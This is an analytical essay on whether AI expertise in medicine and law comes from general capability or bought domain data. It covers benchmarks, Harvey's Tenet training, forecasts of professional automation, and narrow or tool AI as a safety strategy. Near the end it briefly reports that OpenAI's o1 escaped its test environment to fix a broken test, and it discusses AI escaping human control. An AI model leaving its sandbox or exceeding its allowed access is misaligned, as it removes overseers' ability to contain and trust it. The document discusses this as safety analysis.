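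The last few questions may not test medicine. Clinicians who rechecked MedQA for Google in 2024 judged about 7% of its questions unfit for use, because of missing information, wrong official answers or more than one defensible answer. A system can match the official answer to a faulty question only by luck or by having learned it. OpenEvidence may have removed such questions, since it tested on 660 questions and the usual American test set has 1,273.

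On harder tests, Darwin beat the next-best models, scoring 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. These figures also come from the company. Since June, 30% of the NOHARM cases have been public, so a vendor could tune a model to them. An independent run would probably expose this, because when Wu and colleagues deliberately had two models memorise the public cases, both did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

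In November, Medscape announced that its model Clarus scored 88.6% on NOHARM and 85.0% on HealthBench Professional. It listed the best published rival scores as 86.2% and 69.2%, but this comparison omitted Darwin. Including Darwin reduces Clarus's lead on HealthBench Professional from 15.8 points to 2.3.

### Long legal tasks

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark measures whether an AI agent can finish a piece of legal work, using more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task starts with a request of about 50 words, written as if by a partner in the firm, and a folder of client documents. The important facts are spread over several files, among others that hardly matter. The agent has to identify the legal problems and write a document that a partner could review. Experts wrote the rubrics, which average 50 criteria, and the agent fails the task if it misses even one.

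On the Vals AI (2026) leaderboard, the leading general models meet about 95% of the criteria. If their misses were random, they would meet every criterion on about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) of tasks with 50 criteria. Gemini 4 Argon does so on 27.1% of tasks. Some of the difference arises because tasks vary in their number of criteria, and those with fewer are easier to complete, but the misses probably also cluster in certain tasks. This suggests that models, like doctors, are good at some cases and poor at others.

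### How Harvey trained Tenet

In August 2026, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reported that Harvey had released Tenet, a model meant to beat general models at this work. Harvey started from Kimi K3, a general model whose parameters anyone can download, and trained it on about 1,750 simulated matters, using no customer data. The model attempted each task eight times, and another language model marked each attempt against the expert rubric. The reward depended on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result.

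The training then compared the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

If the eight rewards averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, an attempt that earned 0.75 would have an advantage of 1.5, and one that earned 0.50 would have an advantage of −1. Training would make the steps in the first attempt more likely and those in the second less likely. After two months on about 150 advanced chips, Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 10% to 19%.

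On a related contracts test of 50 tasks, Tenet completed one more task than Kimi K3, an increase of two percentage points. Harvey reports this as 20% more tasks completed and a new record, which makes the result sound much stronger than it is.

Because the practice matters had the same structure as the benchmark, Tenet may have learned little more than how to satisfy this kind of rubric. Harvey responds that Tenet also did substantially better than Kimi K3 on two legal tests it had not seen in training. For one, the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software and compared the result with scores Mercor had published. Running Kimi K3 in Harvey's software, without Tenet's additional training, raises its score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so nearly nine points of the improvement come from the software. In the other test, Redline Bench, models negotiate a contract over several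 rounds. Harvey used the standard software for this test, so it is better evidence that the training carried over.

Training hardly changed Tenet's scores on tests of legal knowledge and reasoning. On hard professional questions from Scale AI, for example, its score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which could be chance. Tenet seems to have learned how to carry out a legal task without learning much more law, one of the clearest separations of procedural from domain knowledge reported so far.

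When Harvey announced Tenet, it ranked second on the Legal Agent Benchmark. General models have since passed it, including Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember. According to Vals AI, Muse Ember completes 25.0% of tasks, although GPT-6.2 Astra completes only 16.3%. Vals AI may have changed its version of the test slightly since August, but probably not enough to close a gap of six to eight points. Most of the benchmark is public, so the developers of these models could also have trained on it.

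Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark and lists a system called Astra for Law 6.2, which, judging by its name, is a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The two tie for the fewest serious fabrications, at 0.03 per task, so Astra for Law shows no advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure.

### Learning to delegate

Before a company buys another, its lawyers do due diligence, searching the target's contracts and records for risks. A single task in Harvey's due diligence test can involve 80 million tokens of documents, far more than fits in a model's context. No ordinary system met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

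Harvey and a partner, Baseten, used a different general model, GLM-5.2, as the lead agent in a multi-agent system. It could search the documents with code and send parts of them to sub-agents, each with its own context. The system met 46.1% of the criteria. After they trained GLM-5.2 on examples of its own work in which it had covered the documents thoroughly, the system met 60.1%.

The model's main fault had been delegating too little of the reading. Correcting this didn't require teaching it any law, and the examples came from the model itself, so it could already follow the better procedure but didn't do so reliably. Junior lawyers often have the same problem. Telling the model to delegate more might have achieved part of the gain, but Harvey doesn't report trying this.

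### Images and signals

The best evidence that a specialised system can improve medical care comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the system's marks to help them. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

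In one trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results also showed that radiologists had 44% less reading work. The trial shows that a narrow system is useful, but it didn't test whether a general frontier model would do worse at the same job.

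Direct comparisons mostly favour specialised systems. Neuro-VL beat frontier models on brain scans, and the small MedGemma beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on retinal photographs by 37 points. In 2024, Ruoqi Liu and colleagues trained PULSE, a model for reading heart tracings, on more than a million examples and reported that it was 15% to 30% more accurate on average than general models. The general models in the last two comparisons are now old.

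General models have also been improving quickly at reading images. In September 2025, Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published a test of 50 difficult radiology cases on which specialists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, the group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test was small and compared general models with people, not with radiology software, but general models were evidently still improving.

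*Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong et al., 2025) tested whether broad medical training is needed by comparing general vision-language models, which process images and text, with versions trained on large medical collections. The medical models did better at first on the kinds of image they had been trained on, but the general models matched or beat them after light further training on the task itself. The general models also adapted well to some tasks with unfamiliar kinds of image. These models were small, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from examples of the particular task, and that a good general model can learn from them without broad medical training first.

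### Price, speed and citations

A purpose-built system can also be a better purchase because it is cheaper or faster, even if it isn't more expert. Harvey's Review Table product extracts answers from up to 10,000 documents at a time. Harvey trained another version of GLM-5.2 for this job, and it beat the strongest general models by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. It learned to leave a cell blank when a question didn't apply to a document. In medicine, TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence's new default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds.

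Physicians seem to like such products. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians could use any tool they wanted in some cases, and OpenEvidence (2026) announced that they chose its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. They may have chosen it for its citations, which the trial didn't grade, or because they already used it at work. Popularity is a poor guide to quality here, since only some of the tools they chose were associated with better plans.

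### Which advantages count against the thesis?

| Cause of the advantage | Examples | Bearing on the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Data absent from public text | Hospital records; card payments | Against it only if nobody could write down what the model learns |
| Input other than text | Mammograms; brain scans; heart tracings | Against it, because the skill comes from examples and not from stated facts |
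| Practice on long tasks | Tenet; due diligence | Against the strong form, unless the practice was quick |
| Cost and speed | Review Table; Osler | None; it matters for which system to buy |
| Interface and citations | OpenEvidence | Little, though lawyers and doctors do need to show their sources |

Data that only one organisation holds can give a specialised model a large lead. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported in 2025 that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised its detection rate for one kind of card fraud at large merchants from 59% to 97%. It is reasonable to say that general models lack only the data when the missing knowledge is a rule such as "many small payments from new cards are suspicious", but less so when it consists of patterns that no analyst could put into words.

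The thesis fits image interpretation less well, as Polanyi's example of the X-ray student suggests. A radiologist, whether human or machine, needs more than general capability and written facts. That doesn't mean medicine will always need specialised systems, because general vision models can learn from examples as the student did.

Whether practice counts against the strong form depends on whether "quickly" refers to time or to the amount of experience. Harvey trained Tenet in two months, which is very fast compared with a lawyer's career. But in that time the model made more than 10,000 attempts at legal tasks. A lawyer who finished one such task every working day would need about 40 years to do as many. The model therefore needed a lot of experience to learn the procedural part of expertise.

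The *Thomson Technical Report*, from the legal and tax publisher Thomson Reuters, reports that specialised training improved the company's model on a wide range of abilities, including some the training hadn't targeted, and did little damage to what the model could already do. If training on professional work makes a model better at other things, some of what it learns is general capability, so general capability and domain knowledge are harder to tell apart than the thesis assumes.

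Most of these language systems also start from a general model. Tenet is built on Kimi K3 and the due diligence system on GLM-5.2. Mullie writes that clinical AI needs "more than powerful foundation models", which suggests that Doximity uses one. This supports the view that expertise requires general capability, but it can't show that the rest of expertise is minor, because Kimi K3 without Harvey's training completed only about half as many tasks as Tenet.

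A better test is whether the next general model catches up without specialised training. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, some general models caught up within months. But frontier developers also buy professional data, so those models may have had much the same specialised training as Tenet.

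## Should professional automation be forecast from general trends or one profession at a time?

General models have recently improved at legal work. If general capability produced those gains, a forecaster could use a single trend to predict when law, medicine and finance will be automated. If the gains came from data that developers bought for each field, each profession needs its own forecast, and some may not yet have enough data to make one.

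### Reading dates off a trend

One way to forecast from general trends is to use a capability index such as the ECI. A forecaster finds the index value at which models begin to pass a professional test, then works out when the trend for frontier models will reach that value.

A better-known method uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form,

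chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ˢ)

where t is the time a task takes a person and s shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and an s of 1 would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but to succeed 99% of the time it would have to keep to tasks of about 24 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

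METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can finish measured by how long a person takes, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and possibly every four months in 2024. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). A work year is 50 times as long, which is 5.6 doublings. Models would reach a work year in mid-2028 if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubled every seven.

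Such forecasts have tended to be too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her guess much too conservative because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the outcome was close to the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

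The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the recent pace of doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

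A change in the trend's slope would matter more. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so progress through that range was easier than the growing horizon suggested. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

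### Horizons outside software

METR's 2025 comparison covered nine benchmarks, none of which tested law, medicine or finance. Horizons for programming, contest mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 minutes and a few hours, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

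A domain with a much shorter horizon isn't necessarily far behind. If its horizon is k times shorter than the horizon for software and doubles every d months, then

months to reach software's present level = d × log₂(k)

| Horizon shorter by a factor of | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months | 5.5 years |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months | 11 years |

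Even a hundredfold gap in time horizon closes in two years if the domain improves as fast as software has lately. To forecast when AI will be able to do legal work, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly its time horizon on legal work is doubling more than how long that horizon is now. Nobody has published a good estimate of that doubling time.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that AI does much worse on ordinary work than benchmarks imply, even in computing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with success rates on work that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal gives the actual horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. At the recent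 pace of doubling, a 33-fold gap is a lag of 18 months, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag. Staff may have given the models some tasks that nobody could have done, which would make the actual horizons look too short.

The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These differences appeared within one company, among people whose work is much more alike than a surgeon's and a tax lawyer's.

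One reason for the gap is that METR times people who are new to the project. In its original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as its maintainers did. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to two to eight hours of work for a maintainer. The ratio also roughly measures how much local knowledge speeds up a programmer.

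Judgement is another reason. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with new tasks, including designing evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had still improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

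Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models some of its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capability index. A high index value evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

### Splitting a job into tasks

A forecaster can instead start with a single profession. They list its tasks, rate how far AI could do or speed up each one, and then consider what the law allows, who is liable for mistakes and how demand would respond to lower prices.

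In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine learning researchers, and trained a classifier to extend the labels to 702. They concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the probability at 0.4% for doctors, 3.5% for lawyers, 23% for financial analysts and 94% for paralegals. By 2024, the number of American paralegals had grown by about a third.

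Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania rated tasks instead of whole occupations in 2023. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. They distinguished tasks that a model could speed up by itself (E1) from tasks that would need further software built around it (E2). Their middle measure was

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

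If 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks were E1 and 8 were E2, its exposure would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On this measure, well-paid work with documents was among the most exposed, nearly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's ranking. A high score could mean either that workers produce more or that employers need fewer of them.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic updated this approach in March 2026 by combining such ratings with records of what people used Claude for. They ranked financial analysts among the ten most exposed occupations. In law, they noted that AI still could not represent clients in court. In medicine, authorising drug refills was one of their examples of a task that AI could do in theory but that hardly appeared in the records. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though hiring of young people into those occupations may have slowed.

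Prescription refills show why a forecaster needs to know the rules as well as the technology. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot programme that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions. A forecaster could not have predicted the place or the month from general trends in capability.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, American radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average, roughly 48% more than in 2015. Training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record number of places that year, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought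 he had been right about the direction, though wrong about the timing.

His forecast was better about the technology than about the profession. AI now helps radiologists find more breast cancers with less work, and regulators have cleared hundreds of radiology products. But a Canadian study published in 2013 found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut all reading by 44%, as it did in the Swedish screening trial, it would save about 16% of their time. A 19% rise in scans would then keep the same number of radiologists busy, assuming their other work grew in proportion. An ageing population and cheaper scans can easily produce such a rise over several years.

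Exposure scores have predicted outcomes better in some other occupations. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in highly exposed work, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month on Upwork and earned about 5% less. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found relative declines in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, though other causes may have contributed.

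Most of these workers need no licence, and freelancers sell separate pieces of work that clients can easily buy elsewhere. Radiologists, by contrast, are legally responsible for their reports and work in hospitals that would have to reorganise to do without them. Exposure may therefore predict early change reasonably well where buyers can easily switch, but poorly elsewhere. However, this explanation was formed after the outcomes were known.

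### Tests of finished professional work

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI could do, so researchers have also tested AI on professional work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task took them about seven hours on average to complete. Other professionals then compared the AI and human results without knowing which were which. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model when GDPval was released, matching or beating the human result in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026.

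Success varied widely between occupations. At launch, the best results were around 80% for counter and rental clerks but below 20% for industrial engineers and film editors. Some of this variation reflects file formats more than expertise, since models at the time handled video badly. The tasks also came with the relevant documents and clear instructions, so they left out much of the local knowledge a professional would need.

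The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave a very different impression a month later. Its 240 projects, which include architecture, animation and data analysis, had taken paid freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. An AI system passed a project only if a reasonable client would accept its work. The best system passed 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later passed 3.75%. These scores are old, and the projects include no medicine and little law.

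Mercor's APEX-Agents is the most useful of the three for comparing professions, because the same models do long tasks in each. These were the percentages of tasks the models completed on their first attempt in January 2026.

| Model | Investment banking | Consulting | Corporate law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

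No model's scores differed by more than nine points between professions. By August, Kimi K3 had scored 58.8% on the corporate law part, so law scores rose very quickly if Mercor had not changed its scoring. A forecaster would expect similar scores across professions if general capability dominated, but Mercor also sells training data for all three professions.

The choice of test affects a forecast more than the choice of profession does. Within a few months, the best AI systems scored about 48%, 24% and 2.5% on three tests of economically valuable work. A forecaster who extrapolates from any one of them is making a large assumption about what counts as doing the job.

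### Fifty criteria

Tests disagree partly because some, such as Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, use all-or-nothing marking. On a task with 50 independent criteria, a small change in the chance of meeting each one makes a large difference to the chance of passing.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

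Raising the share of criteria a system meets from 90% to 95% halves the number of faults but leaves more than nine tasks in ten unfinished. Going from 95% to 99% looks like a smaller improvement, but it lets the system finish most tasks. A forecaster who tracks criteria will see progress level off just before the number of finished tasks rises steeply. One who tracks only finished tasks may see almost no progress for years and conclude that the profession is safe from automation.

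Real errors are correlated, because a model that misinterprets a task will fail many of its criteria. Suppose a model meets each criterion 99% of the time on 80% of tasks, but only 79% of the time on the rest, which it misinterprets. Its average is still 95%, but it finishes 48% of tasks instead of the 8% it would finish if its errors were independent. If it failed every criterion on 5% of tasks and none on the others, it would finish 95%.

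This is mostly good news for employers. Independent errors could be anywhere, so someone has to check every piece of work. When a model consistently gets certain kinds of task wrong, a firm can give those tasks to people, although it is hard to recognise them in advance.

Correlated errors also limit the value of repeated attempts. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, and a checker that could pick out a good result would make that the overall success rate. With the same checker, but GPT-5's actual pattern and a 50% chance on the mixed tasks, three attempts would raise the success rate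 to only about 62.5%, and more attempts could not raise it much above 67%. Only a better model, or information that the model lacks, would help with the tasks it always fails.

### Together or one by one

If the strong form of the thesis is right, AI should become able to do the work of law, medicine and finance at about the same time, because developers can supply domain knowledge quickly and expertise requires little beyond that and general capability. Even if the tasks AI could complete in one profession were a tenth as long as in another, it would lag there by only about a year at the recent pace of progress. A low score in a profession today would therefore not mean that automation was far off, and governments would have to prepare for several professions to change at once.

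On the rival view, the order in which professions are automated depends on where developers can get records of good work and build environments in which models can practise. Software and customer support would come early, followed by contract review and financial modelling. Work with slow or private outcomes, such as psychiatry or settlement negotiation, would come later, and small professions might not be automated for a long time because nobody finds it profitable to train models for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gain in coding, alongside lower scores in law and tax, fits this view.

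Even if the rival view is right, professions could still change at about the same time. Developers already buy data from many fields at once, and AI may soon be able to build much of the practice material itself. Progress in law, medicine and finance at nearly the same time would therefore be only weak evidence for the thesis.

### A combined forecast

Statisticians often face this choice between a general average and sparse data on one case, and they usually combine the two. Suppose a forecaster has estimated how fast AI is improving in several professions. Then

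weight on a profession's own trend = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true trends between professions and E is the error variance of this profession's estimate. The general trend gets the rest of the weight. The thesis is largely a claim that V is small.

Suppose the average profession gets three doublings a year, but a few noisy tests of medical work suggest only one a year. Let E equal 1. If V is 0.25, the medical estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the forecast is 2.6 doublings a year. If V is 4, the weight is 0.8 and the forecast is 1.4. Better medical tests would lower E and increase the weight on medicine's own record, whatever one thinks of the thesis.

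The best data for this would be private tests of finished work, given to the same models in every profession, with experts setting the reliability that clients need. A forecaster should then adjust for planned purchases of training data and for how much local knowledge employers are willing to put in a model's context. This produces an estimate of when models will be able to do the work. Forecasting the effect on jobs requires separate estimates of when regulators and insurers will allow models to do the work, how quickly firms will reorganise, and how much more of the work people will buy once it is cheaper.

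Suppose a law firm wants a ten-hour task done with 80% reliability, and models can now manage only 20-minute legal tasks at that reliability. Closing this 30-fold gap would take about 18 months if the manageable task length doubles every 3.6 months, or 34 months if it doubles every seven. If adoption then takes one to five years, widespread use is between two and a half and eight years away. Uncertainty about the doubling time adds less than a year and a half to that range and uncertainty about adoption adds four years, so a forecaster of legal employment would learn more from studying clients, insurers and bar associations than from refining the trend estimate.

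## Can narrow AI be a safety strategy if general models make the best experts?

Some AI researchers hope to get better medicine, law and science from AI without building systems that could escape human control or help people make weapons. They often propose narrow AI, but they use the term to mean three different things.

| Proposal | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-domain systems | The fields in which a system is competent | A program that reads mammograms and can do nothing else |
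| Tool AI | A system's power to act on its own | A general model that advises a doctor but can't prescribe |
| Withheld knowledge | What a general model knows about dangerous subjects | A model whose developer left parts of biology out of its training data |

Strictly speaking, narrow AI means only single-domain systems. If expertise is mostly general capability plus domain knowledge, building them looks like a weak safety strategy, but withholding domain knowledge looks like a fairly strong one. The thesis is less relevant to tool AI, which faces a related objection.

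### Drexler's services and Aguirre's gates

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI need not be a single all-purpose agent. He observed that earlier studies had typically imagined a mind pursuing goals. He started instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. AI can gradually automate the tasks of research and development too, so a company that needed a new ability could have its automated research tools build a service for it. Drexler called this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January, he wrote that the "C" does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). The services would be general as a collection, without any single service having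 to be.

A service in Drexler's sense may still require broad knowledge. Sotala (2020) relays a definition in which a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires understanding engineering, history and science. If diagnosis and legal advice are like translation, the thesis does not rule out Drexler's proposal, but only because he limits each system's task, not its capabilities.

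Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to rule out AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, which he calls closing the "gates" (Aguirre, 2023). *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay's 2025 version, *Keep The Future Human*, describes what to build instead. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the three properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable). He thinks systems with two of them need much more care, and that nobody should build one with all three until it is provably safe.

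Aguirre would therefore allow a highly capable general model that only answers questions. Most doctors and lawyers already use AI this way. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He argues, for example, that physicists need better tools more than they need artificial colleagues. He concedes that some cures would take longer and considers this a real loss. But humanity can get the benefits of more powerful AI later, whereas it might not recover from a disaster.

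The combination that worries Aguirre has since become a more mainstream concern. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, cited early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. It also noted that anyone can now easily get an agent that controls their browser or whole computer.

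### How the thesis undermines single-domain systems

The objection to relying on single-domain systems goes like this:

1. The best performance in medicine or law is largely a by-product of general capability.
2. So a system without much general capability will do that work less well.
3. Hospitals, law firms and governments compete with one another, and most will choose the system that does the work best.
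4. So developers will keep building general systems, whatever safer alternatives exist.

Even people who would like narrow AI to succeed accept something close to the first step. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) starts from the observation that the most competent systems in any particular domain are general ones. This is roughly right for text, but less so for medical images, where purpose-built systems often still lead. The observation also doesn't show that general models' expertise is a by-product of general capability, since frontier developers buy training data from doctors and lawyers.

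The third step is weaker. A hospital can't buy a system that its regulator has banned, and it cares about price and liability as well as accuracy. A single-domain system may also be good enough. If it reads mammograms as reliably as two radiologists, the hospital gains little from a slightly better reader that can also write software, so competition only weakly favours the general system.

The objection is strongest for work where small differences in quality matter a lot and no rule binds every competitor, such as military planning or drug discovery. A developer who accepts the limits alone in these fields loses customers to one who doesn't. Aguirre responds that the limits have to be compulsory. The thesis doesn't refute that, but it means that the limits would sacrifice more performance, which makes governments less likely to agree to them and more likely to cheat.

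### Why tools tend to become agents

Tool AI avoids this objection because it can be as general as its developer likes. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 and 2012 used Google Maps as his example. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive the car.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable, partly for economic reasons. People want to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A person who has to approve every step also limits how fast the whole process can go:

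maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the original time that people still need)

If a contract used to take an hour and a lawyer must still spend 15 minutes checking it, AI can make the work at most four times as fast. A competitor who drops the check has no such limit. Human checking may also stop improving the work much. Gwern's example is chess played with computer help. At first the human partners improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. The same may be happening in medicine. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 still wrote worse plans than frontier models working alone.

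Gwern's other argument is that agents are also better at thinking. Choosing what to read, which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem are all actions, and a system that chooses well gets better answers with less effort. An agent can also decide to only answer, so in principle it can always match a tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

Models did far better at legal research when they could run their own searches, which supports the point about choosing what to read. But searching a case-law database is very different from filing a lawsuit. A hospital could let a model read anything and still require a doctor to sign every prescription. This would slow the work but probably do little harm to the quality of the model's thinking. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore counts against forbidding all actions, but much less against forbidding the few that could do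 serious harm. The economic argument still applies to those.

Developers may also find it hard to keep a capable model passive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Among its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. But competition can also push developers away from agents. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, agents make mistakes and fraudsters can hijack them, and these risks have become a major reason organisations hold back from using them.

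### Restricting a general model to one use

A developer might avoid the loss of performance by starting with a general model and restricting it to one job. Most purpose-built language systems, including Harvey's Tenet, already start from a general model. But specialising a model can leave its other abilities largely intact, as Thomson Reuters found. That benefits customers but doesn't help anyone who wants those abilities removed. A filter that blocks non-legal questions doesn't remove them either, and it offers no protection if the model's parameters leak.

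A truly narrow version would have to lack the other abilities. Michaud and colleagues studied how to make one, either by training a narrow network from scratch or by cutting it out of a general one. They argue that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier for researchers to understand and verify. They also argue that a narrow system is less likely to get out of control, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate by itself in the world.

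They tested training from scratch on an artificial puzzle. Each network received a string of 64 ones and zeros and had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. There were four simple tasks, each with its own four positions, and a compound task that used all 16 of those positions. Extra bits specified the task. Of 40 networks trained on the simple tasks and the compound task together, 27 learned the compound task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the compound task alone learned it.

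This is probably because there are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding 15 of the 16 doesn't help, because the last bit can always reverse the answer. A network that has already learned the four simple tasks only has to combine their results. Michaud and colleagues think something similar may partly explain why general models do so well at specialised work. If legal reasoning depends on simpler skills that people mostly display outside legal writing, a model trained only on law might learn it very slowly.

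They acknowledge that the puzzle is an extreme case, because partly learning a real skill usually earns partial credit. They also point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on the web. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but it doesn't show that medicine or law does.

Cutting a skill out of a general network is hard for a different reason, because the network can spread several skills over many of the same neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate compound tasks and then removed the neurons that mattered least to one of them. A little retraining restored the task they wanted to keep, but it often partly restored the other one too. The amount of overlap varied between networks. For these tasks, extra training that pushed whole neurons towards zero let the researchers remove more neurons, and the unwanted task didn't return.

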